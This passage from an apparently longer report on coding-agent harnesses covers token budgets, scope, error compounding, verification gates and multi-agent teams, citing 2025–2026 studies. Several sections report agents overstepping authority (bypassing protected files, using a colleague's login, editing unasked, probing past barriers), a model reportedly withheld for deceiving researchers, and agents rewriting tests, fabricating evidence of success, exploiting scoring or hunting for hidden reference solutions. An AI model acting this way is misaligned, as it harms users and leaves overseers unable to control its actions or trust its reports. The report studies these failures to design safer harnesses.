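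Some code is also easier to search than other code. Trivedi and Schmitt built pairs of clean and messy repositories, and the average saving on clean code was only 7 to 8% because the effect varied by task. Claude Code used 10.7% fewer input tokens on the clean version for tasks that spanned several modules, but 1.8% more for tasks centred on one very complex function, because the clean version spread the same logic over more places.

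In one project, the clean version replaced two functions, each several hundred lines long, with short, well-named ones. The agent could search for the right name, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. In another, the clean-up added helper functions but left the main logic as it was, and the agent used 8% more. Individual tasks ranged from 47% fewer to 44% more, so cleaning up code would be an unreliable way to save tokens.

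Comments can also add to what an agent has to read. In one pair, the clean version had about 8,000 more lines of comments than the messy one and used 1% more input tokens. After the researchers removed redundant comments, it used 18% fewer. The size of this change is uncertain because runs vary so much, but it fits with the poor results for overviews.

### Changes nobody asked for

A scoped prompt helps only if the agent keeps to it, and agents' patches look too large. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) studied 7,660 successful patches by 18 models in GitHub Copilot CLI, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who fixed the same issue.

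Most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%), which a reviewer may welcome. The added tests caught 68% of the bugs the researchers planted in a sample of the patches. This is the reason to let the agent add tests in the scoped leap-year task, which a strict rule to edit only `dates.py` would forbid.

Goel and colleagues undid each block of changed code separately and reran the benchmark's tests, counting the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. By this measure, 11% of the agents' blocks were unneeded, compared with about 14% of the developers'. But tests don't cover everything a developer intended. Under a stricter check that also compared the program's behaviour on extra inputs, the agents did 4.5 percentage points worse. That check favours the developers because it uses their patches as the standard, so the two groups are roughly even.

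The unneeded code still matters, because 89% of the blocks that the researchers checked changed how the program behaved. In the leap-year task, such a block could make the parser also accept two-digit years. Models with similar resolve rates can leave very different amounts of unneeded code. Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task, and Sonnet 5 left 0.34.

Stopping earlier would barely reduce unneeded code. When Goel and colleagues cut each run off at the first point where the agent's own tests all passed, the share of code that was needed rose only from 70.0% to 71.0%, because the agent had already written most of the unneeded code by then. Asking the model to justify each part of its patch, and dropping what it couldn't justify, removed about a third of the unneeded code and broke 1.8% of the patches. Automatically undoing every block that wasn't needed to pass the available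 tests removed two thirds of the unneeded code, but 11% of those patches no longer solved the task.

More review can also widen a patch. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a reviewer agent and a critic agent discuss the work. On one astropy issue, a single agent solved the task with a 24-line patch. With the reviewers, it also handled a case that the reviewer had only wondered about, and the resulting 32-line patch failed the hidden tests.

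### Acts nobody authorised

A reviewer can see an unwanted edit in the patch and reject it. But other actions outside the task, such as deleting data or using someone else's account, may do harm before anyone reviews the work.

Stating the scope in the prompt seems to prevent many unauthorised actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) compared prompts that stated what the agent was authorised to do with the same prompts without that statement. Claude Code exceeded its authority in 0.0% of scenarios with the statement and 17.1% without it. The 17.1% is consistent with 13 out of 76 scenarios, and with a sample that small, the true rate with the statement could still be nearly 4%.

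*SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorised acts in 19.5% of ordinary-looking tasks, over 10,000 runs. The rate ranged from 4.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI to 57.2% for GLM-5 in OpenHands. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so these are not rates for everyday use.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tried to make their tests more realistic by starting from 100 real coding sessions. They cut each one off partway through and had another model play the user and supply the tool results from there. The table shows how often each model overstepped in 100 sessions.

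| Situation | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions, and the agent edits files | 6 | 15 | 31 |
| Written instructions forbid changes to a protected file, and the agent gets around the protection | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Without the written instructions, all three models got around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, perhaps because they treated it as a fault. In a third situation, each model used a colleague's login in between 1 and 6 sessions. Some of the edits in the first row changed only comments or documentation. The average overreach was also mild, scoring 1.4 to 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

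The drop from about 90 sessions to 0 or 13 is the best argument for instruction files so far. Studies that score agents only on the hidden tests can't detect this benefit, because an agent can pass every test and still do something it had no permission to do.

Overreach has also been a factor in at least one decision not to release a model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that safety concerns had led it not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers and act beyond the scope of its tasks in internal tests. The deception may have mattered more than the overreach, but people expected this model to be especially good at working without human help, which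 is when overreach is hardest to notice.

### Bounded tasks as a safety idea

The idea that bounded tasks are safer predates today's coding agents. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that very capable AI could be a collection of services, each delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time, rather than a single agent with open-ended goals. A system whose task has an end gains little from extra power or from continuing to run afterwards.

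The scoped leap-year task fits this description, but a coding agent is only partly the kind of system Drexler has in mind. Its underlying model is general, and the task is narrow mostly because of the prompt. Lim and Neo's sessions lasted at most three exchanges after the cut, but the models still overstepped.

Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposes limiting how hard a system optimises. A maximiser searches for the action with the highest score, and if the score omits something important, the winning action may be a harmful one that no person would have considered. A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of actions, such as a model of what competent people do. It ranks those actions by expected score and picks at random from the top share *q*. This makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted source, so

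expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the trusted source ÷ *q*.

If the source produces a destructive action once in a million times, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 selects one at most once in 100,000 times, however high the action's score.

The guarantee is useful only if the model that supplies the actions rarely causes harm. If that model gets around a protected file in 90% of cases, dividing by 0.1 gives a limit of 900%, which rules out nothing. A similar limit applies when a harness generates several patches and keeps the one with the best score. With four patches, the chance that the chosen one is harmful is at most four times the chance for a single patch.

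### What a budget cannot limit

A token or money budget limits how much an agent does but doesn't affect which actions it chooses. It works well against harm that grows with the amount of work, such as a large bill or hundreds of unwanted edits. But a command that deletes a database might take only 20 tokens to write, which costs 0.03 cents at Sonnet's prices. Any budget large enough to fix the leap-year bug would also cover that command.

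Limiting what an agent can do requires permissions. Generally, the agent should work on a copy of the project, with access only to what the task needs and no credentials for live systems, and a person should approve anything irreversible. The agent can break an instruction such as "Edit only `dates.py`" unless something outside its control enforces it. Checking the changed files against the permitted ones after the run uses no tokens, but it can't undo a deletion elsewhere.

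Permissions and budgets are also both necessary, because an agent that meets a barrier may keep looking for a way past it. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, Kimi K3 tried six ways. A turn limit cuts off such attempts, and a "blocked" exit lets the agent end the task instead of starting them.

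## How do errors build up over many steps, and what stops them?

An agent can stay within its budget and scope and still fail because it builds on an early mistake. Suppose a job has 20 stages, each stage succeeds with probability *p* = 0.98, and one bad stage ruins the result. If the stages are independent, the job succeeds with probability

pⁿ = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

Each stage almost always works, yet a third of the jobs fail.

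Now add a verification gate after each stage, meaning a check that the work has to pass before the next stage begins. Say that the gate catches 80% of errors, never rejects good work, and allows one retry. For each stage:

- The first attempt succeeds: 0.98
- The first attempt fails, the gate catches the error, and the retry succeeds: 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.0157
- Total: 0.9957

If each stage succeeds independently with probability 0.9957, the probability that all 20 succeed is 0.9957²⁰ ≈ 0.92. Retries add little generation because only 1.6% of stages need one, but the harness has to run every check.

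More than 90% of the remaining failures are errors that the gate missed, so more retries would hardly help. Unlimited retries would raise the success rate from 91.7% to 92.2%, while a gate that caught 95% of errors would raise it to 97.3%. If the original gate also rejected 5% of good work, the success rate would drop to 84%, although nearly all the added failures would be runs that stopped with a warning.

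### What the model leaves out

The equation assumes that no later stage repairs an earlier mistake, which is too pessimistic for agents that often correct themselves. It also assumes that *p* stays constant throughout the job. Evidence from real runs suggests that whether the agent notices an error soon enough matters most.

*Failure as a Process* examined 1,184 failed runs on terminal tasks by seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median failed run lasted 27 turns, and the agent made the decisive error by turn 7. Visible signs of trouble typically appeared around turn 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to change into a repository's directory. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent built a website in the wrong directory. It got its first error message 21 turns later, when it tried to commit the files.

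Successful and failed runs produced visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones. Some of that gap may exist because harder tasks produce signals that are harder to interpret.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those 68 no agent acted on it. One agent noted that the distances it was checking were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified. Most of the tasks were question answering. The counts are rough because a language model did the annotation and no human checked it.

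### Simple tasks over many turns

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether *p* stays constant, using a task that required no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns.

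The researchers then replaced some of the earlier answers in the history with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though they scored each addition separately, so starting from a wrong total did not count against it. Large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed almost perfectly accurate with a long, correct history but got worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not get worse when the history contained errors. Removing old turns also helped the non-thinking models, but this task suits that approach because the next turn needs only the latest total.

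Later experiments show that a harness can protect information that has to stay exact by repeating it. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records, one at a time, and number each answer. The count was never wrong in 8,000 turns. When Serval raised one number in the history by 10, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When the correct count was repeated before every message, the model recovered within two turns in all 20. Irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in every run. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and it ran with thinking turned off, but repeating a short list of facts adds few tokens with any model.

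In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute a cryptographic hash through 196 tool calls, carrying four large numbers from call to call. If each call were 99% accurate, only 14% of runs would succeed. With one provider, 34 of 105 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those answers were right. The success rate was therefore 62% among completed runs and 20% among all runs, though some of the unfinished runs were development tests that the researchers had stopped.

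Success fell sharply when the harness left the model's earlier reasoning out of the history, whereas Sinha and colleagues had found that a shorter history helped. Both results can hold if shortening the history is safe only when the remaining text contains everything the model needs for its next turn.

Current models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), agents write code that simulates events in a 3D scene. When run in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored about a fifth as much on 13-stage sequences as on short ones. Astra's score fell much less in Codex, so the harness probably causes some of the decline.

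### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took the short history to its extreme. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model without a thinking mode, and treated every move as a separate task:

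1. The harness gives the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asks for the next move and the resulting position.
2. It asks several times and discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since such answers are more often wrong.
3. It accepts an answer once that answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the accepted position to a new call with no other history.

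If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), a lead of *k* votes picks the right answer with probability

pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a run without voting would almost certainly fail. A run that accepts an answer once it leads by two votes would finish the puzzle 35% of the time, and one that requires a lead of three would finish 99.9% of the time. The actual run made no errors. A three-vote lead needs at least three calls per move, and the lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

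This shows that errors do not have to accumulate, but the puzzle is an unusually favourable case. The prompt included the strategy, and every move has one correct answer that a program can compare exactly. Two good patches for the same bug rarely match word for word, so a coding harness cannot simply count votes. The equation also assumes that errors are independent, but the same mistake recurred on a few moves, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

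Pai and Xian found that voting corrected errors in individual calculations but did not help when the model running the procedure failed to track its numbers correctly. For coding, the method's use of small tasks with clean, checked starting points is probably more useful than its voting.

### Building on code that is already wrong

In a software project, errors also stay in the files, so starting the agent with a fresh history does not remove them. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents keep extending their own code. It took 73 features from the histories of 53 real projects and divided each into 2 to 10 stages. In one task, the agent first adds a command that starts a job, then one that starts a job and waits for it, then support for files. SlopCodeBench, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, uses hand-written stages.

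Ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, worked through each feature in a single session. The researchers ran hidden tests after every stage but never told the agent the results.

| | All ten agents | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage passes | 62.7% | 83.6% |
| Whole feature works at the end | 28.5% | 49.3% |

The compounding model fits the short tasks well. When every earlier stage had passed, the next stage passed 70.1% of the time, and this rate did not decline at later stages. The model therefore predicts that 0.627 × 0.701 ≈ 44% of two-stage features will work, and 44.4% did. It predicts 15% for five stages, but only 1.5% of features with five or more stages worked. Perhaps those features have harder stages. The final tests also cover the whole feature, and a quarter of the runs that passed their last stage failed the final tests.

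Agents passed the tests for a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time if they had passed the previous stage, but only 22.6% of the time if they had failed it. Some of this gap could be because weaker agents fail more at every stage, but 72.9% of the later failures involved a defect from an earlier stage. Agents rarely broke working code. Among runs whose new feature worked at the end, only 3.3% had damaged the project's existing behaviour.

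In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not detect the earlier error. It detected the error in 50 cases and repaired it in 34 of them. Thinking may keep a model from repeating mistakes in its history, but it evidently doesn't make the model go back and check the code.

### Stages, retries and rollback

Designers of harnesses use six main patterns against these errors.

| Pattern | What it catches | What it costs |
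|---|---|---|
| Fixed stages | Skipped steps and endless wandering | Freedom to change the order when the task needs it |
| Gates | Errors that the tests cover | Time to run the tests, and some good work rejected |
| Retry limit | Repeated repairs of the wrong cause | A few slow successes |
| Checkpoint and rollback | Damage done since the last good version | Any good work done since then |
| Fresh context for each task | Mistakes and clutter in the history | Turns spent finding the relevant code again |
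| Escalation to a person | Missing information and wrong plans | A person's time, and a delay |

The best-known early agent with fixed stages is Agentless, which Guo and colleagues tested. It always locates the fault, then writes several patches, then picks one. A free loop instead lets the model choose every action, which suits tasks whose steps aren't known in advance. *StateM* (2026) combines the two approaches. The model chooses its own actions within a phase, but a program outside the model's history records the current phase and runs checks before allowing the next one. If a check fails, the program can send the agent to a repair phase. StateM scored 95.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

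**Retry limits.** In *Failure as a Process*, successful recoveries took a median of 5 turns and failed attempts took 12. Repeatedly trying to fix the wrong cause accounted for 39% of the turns wasted after a run could no longer succeed. An agent that has tried for much longer than a recovery normally takes should probably reconsider its diagnosis or hand the task over.

**Rollback.** Saving a version of the files after every gate uses almost no resources, but restoring one is often not enough to fix a failed run. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. They also cite research in which restored agents repeated actions they had already completed, including payments.

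A harness also has to roll back far enough to remove the error. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a tool that tries to find the decisive error in a failed run. It was right in 54 to 57% of cases when the error came in the middle of the run, but in only 19 to 26% when it came in the first fifth. Most of its wrong guesses were too late, by 14.5 turns on average, and rolling back to the turn it picked would keep the error. The harness can instead return to the last version that passed a gate, which works without locating the error as long as the gate did not miss it.

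Starting each task with a fresh context can also save money. In the earlier worked example, the input for four 20-turn runs would cost a little over half as much as the input for one 80-turn run, not counting the turns each new run spends exploring the code.

Escalating to a person takes more time than any other gate. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a Google study in which the author of an average change spent about 60 minutes of active work between sending it for review and submitting it. That time is best spent on early checks, because about four fifths of the FeatureArc runs that failed and never recovered had first gone wrong in the first two stages. Even telling the agent that a stage had failed might help, since agents usually repaired the errors they noticed, but the experiment did not test this.

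### One agent, or a coder and a tester?

An agent that checks its own work may repeat the same misunderstanding, so Hamdi and colleagues also tried a pair of agents in their engineering study. Each run with the pair had the same token and time limits as a single-agent run.

The coder writes the program and can run it at most three times before it must submit a version to the tester. The tester reads the task description and writes its own tests. It can run the coder's program but cannot see the source code. It sends back written comments and the names of the failing tests, keeps its tests for the next version, and alone decides when the program is finished.

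| Set-up | Can run code | Chance that three attempts all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one response | No | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, one response | No | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, single agent in the simpler harness | Yes | 77.1% |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | Yes | 84.7% |
| Astra codes, Fable tests | Yes | 88.8% |

One run shows how the tester can help. Fable's first program for simulating a stretched material matched a known solution almost exactly. Astra, the tester, then tried other shapes and loads, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one calculation, but 4 tests still failed. Further tests exposed a second mistake, and the third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests as well as the benchmark's own.

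With Fable as the coder, the coder and tester together produced 75 correct programs in 85 runs, only one more than Fable had produced in single responses. With Astra as the coder, the number rose from 70 to 79. These results do not prove that two agents are better than one, because Hamdi and colleagues never ran either model as a single agent that could execute code. The gains may come from running the program rather than from having a separate tester.

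The better pair cost $65.72 for 85 runs, compared with $38.54 for Opus 5 as a single agent. Fable and Astra charge about twice as much per token as Opus 5, so the pair may not have used more tokens than the single agent. No run by either pair reached a limit, so the results don't show which set-up would do better on a tight budget.

### When the loop only has to pass the tests

A harness that repeats an agent's work until the tests pass selects for code that passes the tests. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability *c*, and a wrong attempt still passes with probability *f*. The share of accepted results that are correct is

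c ÷ (c + (1 − c)·f)

The gate described at the start of this section misses 20% of errors, so *f* = 0.2. When 98% of attempts are correct, 99.6% of accepted results are correct, but when only 10% of attempts are correct, only 36% of accepted results are. A passing test is therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, which also get the most retries. If the agent learns to satisfy the tests without solving the problem, *f* rises and even fewer of the accepted results are correct.

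Tests that the agent writes can be very weak evidence that its code works. In FeatureArc, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, barely above the 50.4% rate for all stages. When the agent's tests failed at the end of a stage, it usually dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes or older than them. It checked this by running the same test on the original code in only 23 of 321 cases. A harness could run that check automatically without using tokens.

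In the engineering study, single agents submitted 926 programs, and 249 of them (27%) were wrong. Hamdi and colleagues used language models to classify what had gone wrong with the checking in those 249 runs:

- In 73%, the tests left out relevant cases.
- In 70%, the agent relied on general checks that a wrong program can also pass.
- In 29%, the tests contained the same mistake as the program.
- In 12%, the agent changed a test, or explained away its result, instead of fixing the program.
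- In 6%, the agent changed the program after testing it and submitted the untested version.

The categories overlap. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, allowed an error larger than the movement it was supposed to calculate, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its own wrong output.

Most of these failures look like poor testing, but some agents do cheat. Bhati cites a rate of 13.8% for the long projects in SWE-Marathon, counting runs in which the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. In *Failure as a Process*, agents supported a claim of success with fabricated evidence in 26% of the failed runs, usually once the run was past saving. (Cheating can also spread between agents that work together.)

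Writing more tests does not necessarily help agents succeed. Bhati describes a study in which agents wrote tests about as often on the SWE-bench tasks they failed as on those they solved, and prompting them to write more tests did not significantly change the outcome.

Hidden tests are a better safeguard because the agent cannot edit or copy them, provided the harness keeps them out of its reach. In trial runs of the engineering study, agents searched outside their workspace for the reference solutions, and the researchers had to isolate the agents. The tests also stop being independent if the harness reports their results after every retry, since the loop then selects for passing them too. It is safer to keep one set of tests for a single final check on the exact version the agent submits.

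Independent review can catch mistakes that no test covers, but the reviewer needs the task's requirements as well as the agent's record. In *Failure as a Process*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of each run and judged whether the run had already failed beyond recovery. It detected 18.2% of such failures when it was given only the task's name and 28.8% when it was also given the main requirements. For runs in which the agent had ignored a stated requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%.

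Review by a different model is no guarantee either. The testers in the engineering study approved 16 wrong programs in 170 runs.

The harness can also report a false success. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched 58 records of one multi-agent system and found that in 26 of them the provider's content filter had cut off the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

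## Do teams of agents and very long runs repay their cost?

An orchestrator usually divides a task by calling a tool that starts a subagent and gives it a written job. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) built a simple harness of this kind in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. A lead agent reads the whole task and writes a job for each worker. Each worker sees only its own job and works on the shared files. The lead then has to combine the pieces into one program.

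If subagents can start their own subagents, the number of agents grows quickly. When one agent starts five and each of those starts five more, 31 agents run (1 + 5 + 25). With a $2 limit per agent, they can spend $62 in total without any agent exceeding its limit. One more level would bring the total to 156 agents and $312.

A $10 task therefore needs one pool that covers every agent. The parent should also hold back part of it, because merging and checking come last, when the money is most likely to have run out. One possible split is:

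| Use | Budget |
|---|---|
| Reading the task and dividing it | $1.00 |
| Five subagents at $1.20 each | $6.00 |
| Merging their work | $1.50 |
| Testing the result and fixing what fails | $1.50 |

A subagent that starts five helpers has to pay for them from its own $1.20. If it keeps 20 cents, each helper gets 20 cents, which would pay for the input of about 20 turns in the earlier worked example. Usually the subagent would do better to finish the job itself. The harness reserves and charges these amounts in one shared ledger, and returns any money a subagent doesn't use to the pool.

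*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents share one pool of tokens for both work and coordination. The pool counts only the tokens that models write. In a pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so if the pool had counted input, duplicated prompts would have used most of a team's budget. Leaving out input is reasonable for comparing designs, but a company pays for duplicated prompts too, so its pool should include them.

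### Where a team's tokens go

Splitting a long run into shorter ones can reduce re-reading, so the number of agents doesn't by itself explain the cost. Teams also do more work. In Samway and colleagues' tests, they made 44 to 140 tool calls per task, compared with about 20 for a single agent.

Much of the extra work done by a team of agents can be discussion. *Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) recorded the tokens used by ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents play roles such as programmer, reviewer and tester. ChatDev ran with GPT-5 on 30 small programs, ranging from a Fibonacci generator to a chess game. Code review used an average of 59.4% of the tokens, and writing the first version used 8.6%. The testing stage ran in only 12 of the 30 tasks and used an average of 10.3% of the tokens in those, or about 4% across all 30.

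Code review here means a dialogue in which the programmer also revises the code, so the 59.4% includes some useful edits. The study has no comparison without the review, so we can't tell whether the review improved the programs.

Input made up 53.9% of all tokens, which Salim and colleagues interpret as evidence of a "communication tax" on agents that pass code back and forth. That seems doubtful, because input is usually a much larger share when a coding agent works alone. In the median call at JetBrains, there were about 400 times as many input tokens as output tokens.

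The best-known figure for the cost of a team comes from Anthropic, which reported in 2025 that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. The figure doesn't show how much additional agents add to the cost of a coding task, because the system searched for information rather than writing code, and a single agent also uses far more tokens than a chat. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in the system's performance, so one agent with the same token budget might do as well.

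### One agent or many on the same budget

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) is the most direct test for coding. The researchers had Codex build whole programs, with and without permission to use up to 20 subagents at once, on 30 tasks drawn at random from each of two benchmarks. NL2Repo provides a written specification of a Python library. ProgramBench also provides a working copy of the program, which the agent can run but whose source code it can't read. The table gives the average share of hidden tests passed and the average cost per task.

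| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7%, $3.02 | 70.6%, $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2%, $5.69 | 77.4%, $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5%, $1.77 | 71.0%, $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5%, $5.50 | 84.2%, $14.30 |

(The costs for the two newer models use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices.)

The gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol with the same set-up on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from one task, on which the single agent scored 13% and the team scored 88%.

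At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the team. After each had spent $3 per ProgramBench task with GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent averaged 67.6% and the team averaged zero, because the team didn't yet have a program that worked from end to end. A tight budget is therefore especially risky for a team, which can finish several parts but run out of money before it has a working program.

The team didn't save time on ProgramBench either, where both set-ups took about 40 minutes. On NL2Repo, the team finished in 19 minutes instead of 27.

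Other comparisons mostly had similar results. *PACE* (2026) pools 474 comparisons from eight studies in which the single agent could also make several attempts or had a similar budget. Teams scored about 4 percentage points lower than single agents on average. The pool includes debates between agents over exam questions, which have little in common with building software.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. A message between agents can't contain more information about the task than the sender had, and it often contains less. An agent that makes perfect use of its whole history should therefore do at least as well as a team with the same number of reasoning tokens. In their tests on multi-step questions, single agents matched or beat teams. The argument fails when an agent makes poor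 use of its history, which is more likely in a long coding run.

Cooperation can also introduce mistakes. Bhati cites CooperBench, a set of more than 600 tasks for pairs of coding agents. Pairs were about 30% less successful than a single agent doing both parts, partly because the agents communicated poorly and didn't keep to what they had agreed.

Some evidence does favor teams. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a team led by Claude Haiku 4.5 beat a single Haiku agent on three of four kinds of task, even though the single agent kept revising until it had spent as much as the team. However, the team could apparently give work to other models with different strengths, so teamwork alone may not explain its advantage.

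### Hard tasks and very long runs

On ProgramBench, Lyu and colleagues found larger gains on hard tasks. They repeated the comparison on 16 of these tasks and added a cheaper alternative, a single agent with one extra sentence in its prompt. That sentence told the agent to try out the reference program before writing any code and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing.

| Model | One agent | Change with subagents | Change with the extra sentence |
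|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 points, cost +275% | +6.7 points, cost +50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 points, cost +291% | +0.8 points, cost +5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 points, cost +176% | −1.5 points, cost −9% |

The single GPT-5.6 Sol agent's main problem seems to have been stopping too early. In all 17 of its runs that the researchers read, it stopped right after one of its own checks passed. In one run, it declared a database tool finished without ever connecting it to a database. The extra sentence partly fixed this at little cost, although a few tasks account for much of its average benefit (the median gain was only 1.3 points). GPT-6.1 Sol works longer before it stops, so subagents and the extra sentence have less to improve.

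Lyu and colleagues also kept agents from stopping early on three hard tasks. Each time an agent stopped, the harness prompted it to continue, for up to 20 hours with one agent and usually 4 hours with a team. An extended team run with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $500 on average, compared with less than $20 for an ordinary run. At equal cost, the team finished clearly ahead of the single agent on one task, slightly ahead on another, and behind on the third.

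Part of the team's advantage may come from starting with an empty history. In all six comparisons, a single agent whose history the researchers cleared every three hours improved faster during the first hour than an agent that kept its history. In one of them, the agent with the old history spent an hour on the only open item in its notes. Six hours later it still passed the same tests, whereas fresh sessions had gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour. The final scores were close in the other five comparisons, so clearing the history mostly saved time.

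A new team starting from the same code improved it sooner than the fresh single-agent sessions did, but at equal cost the team's improvement was no larger. When a long run has stopped improving, it is therefore sensible to try restarting one agent with its notes and code before paying for a team.

### Extra agents are most useful before coding starts

Samway and colleagues used all 200 ProgramBench tasks to test which part of the work is worth delegating. Teams scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much, and most took longer. A team of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that delegated only planning did as well as one that delegated planning, coding and checking, and it cost half as much. Its planners ran the reference program to find out how it behaved, and the lead agent then wrote and checked the code itself.

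Planners can also be cheap. A team with a Sol lead and planners running Luna, a much cheaper model, achieved 47.5% of the improvement of an all-Sol team for 13.9% of the extra cost. A team whose Luna workers wrote code did worse than Sol working alone. Lyu and colleagues also found that Luna subagents lowered the score, probably because the subagents were writing parts of the program.

Planning teams kept improving up to 16 workers, the largest number tested, while extra coders and checkers stopped helping after four. But the advantage of planning depends on the task. Delegating the coding worked best on another benchmark, where the agent receives the layout of the code in advance.

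Samway and colleagues never gave the single agent a team's budget, so these results don't show that a team is the best use of the extra money. The single agent made about 20 tool calls, which suggests that it stopped early, and a longer run might have found much of what the planners found. The two studies' results also conflict on task difficulty, since Samway and colleagues saw the largest gains on easy tasks.

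### When nobody checks the whole program

Dividing a task can leave no agent responsible for the result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. Each had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. On the test data, catching 95% would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements.

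The researchers ran each set-up about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. More capable models don't always have a larger gap, since Mythos Preview had the smallest, at 3 points, on a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation.

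A language model then read the records of the sepsis runs. Teams tested the complete program less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they noticed it. After the researchers adjusted for these behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4, as one would expect if diffusion of responsibility caused most of it. The same adjustment explained much less of the gap on the recommender.

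The table shows how much each change to the team improved the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the models.

| Set-up | Change from the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| The manager writes a safety document for everyone | +15 points |
| One coder becomes the safety lead | +26 points |
| Both | +32 points |
| Single agent, for comparison | +24 points |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could edit any file. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

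A higher score here also means more spending on treatment, so it reflects a different trade-off between the two goals rather than better code. Each coder had a narrow scope, and agents often left a problem alone because it was outside their part. An orchestrator that assigns narrow jobs should therefore also assign one agent to test the whole, with permission to fix what it finds and a budget reserved for that work.

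### One accepted cheat can spread

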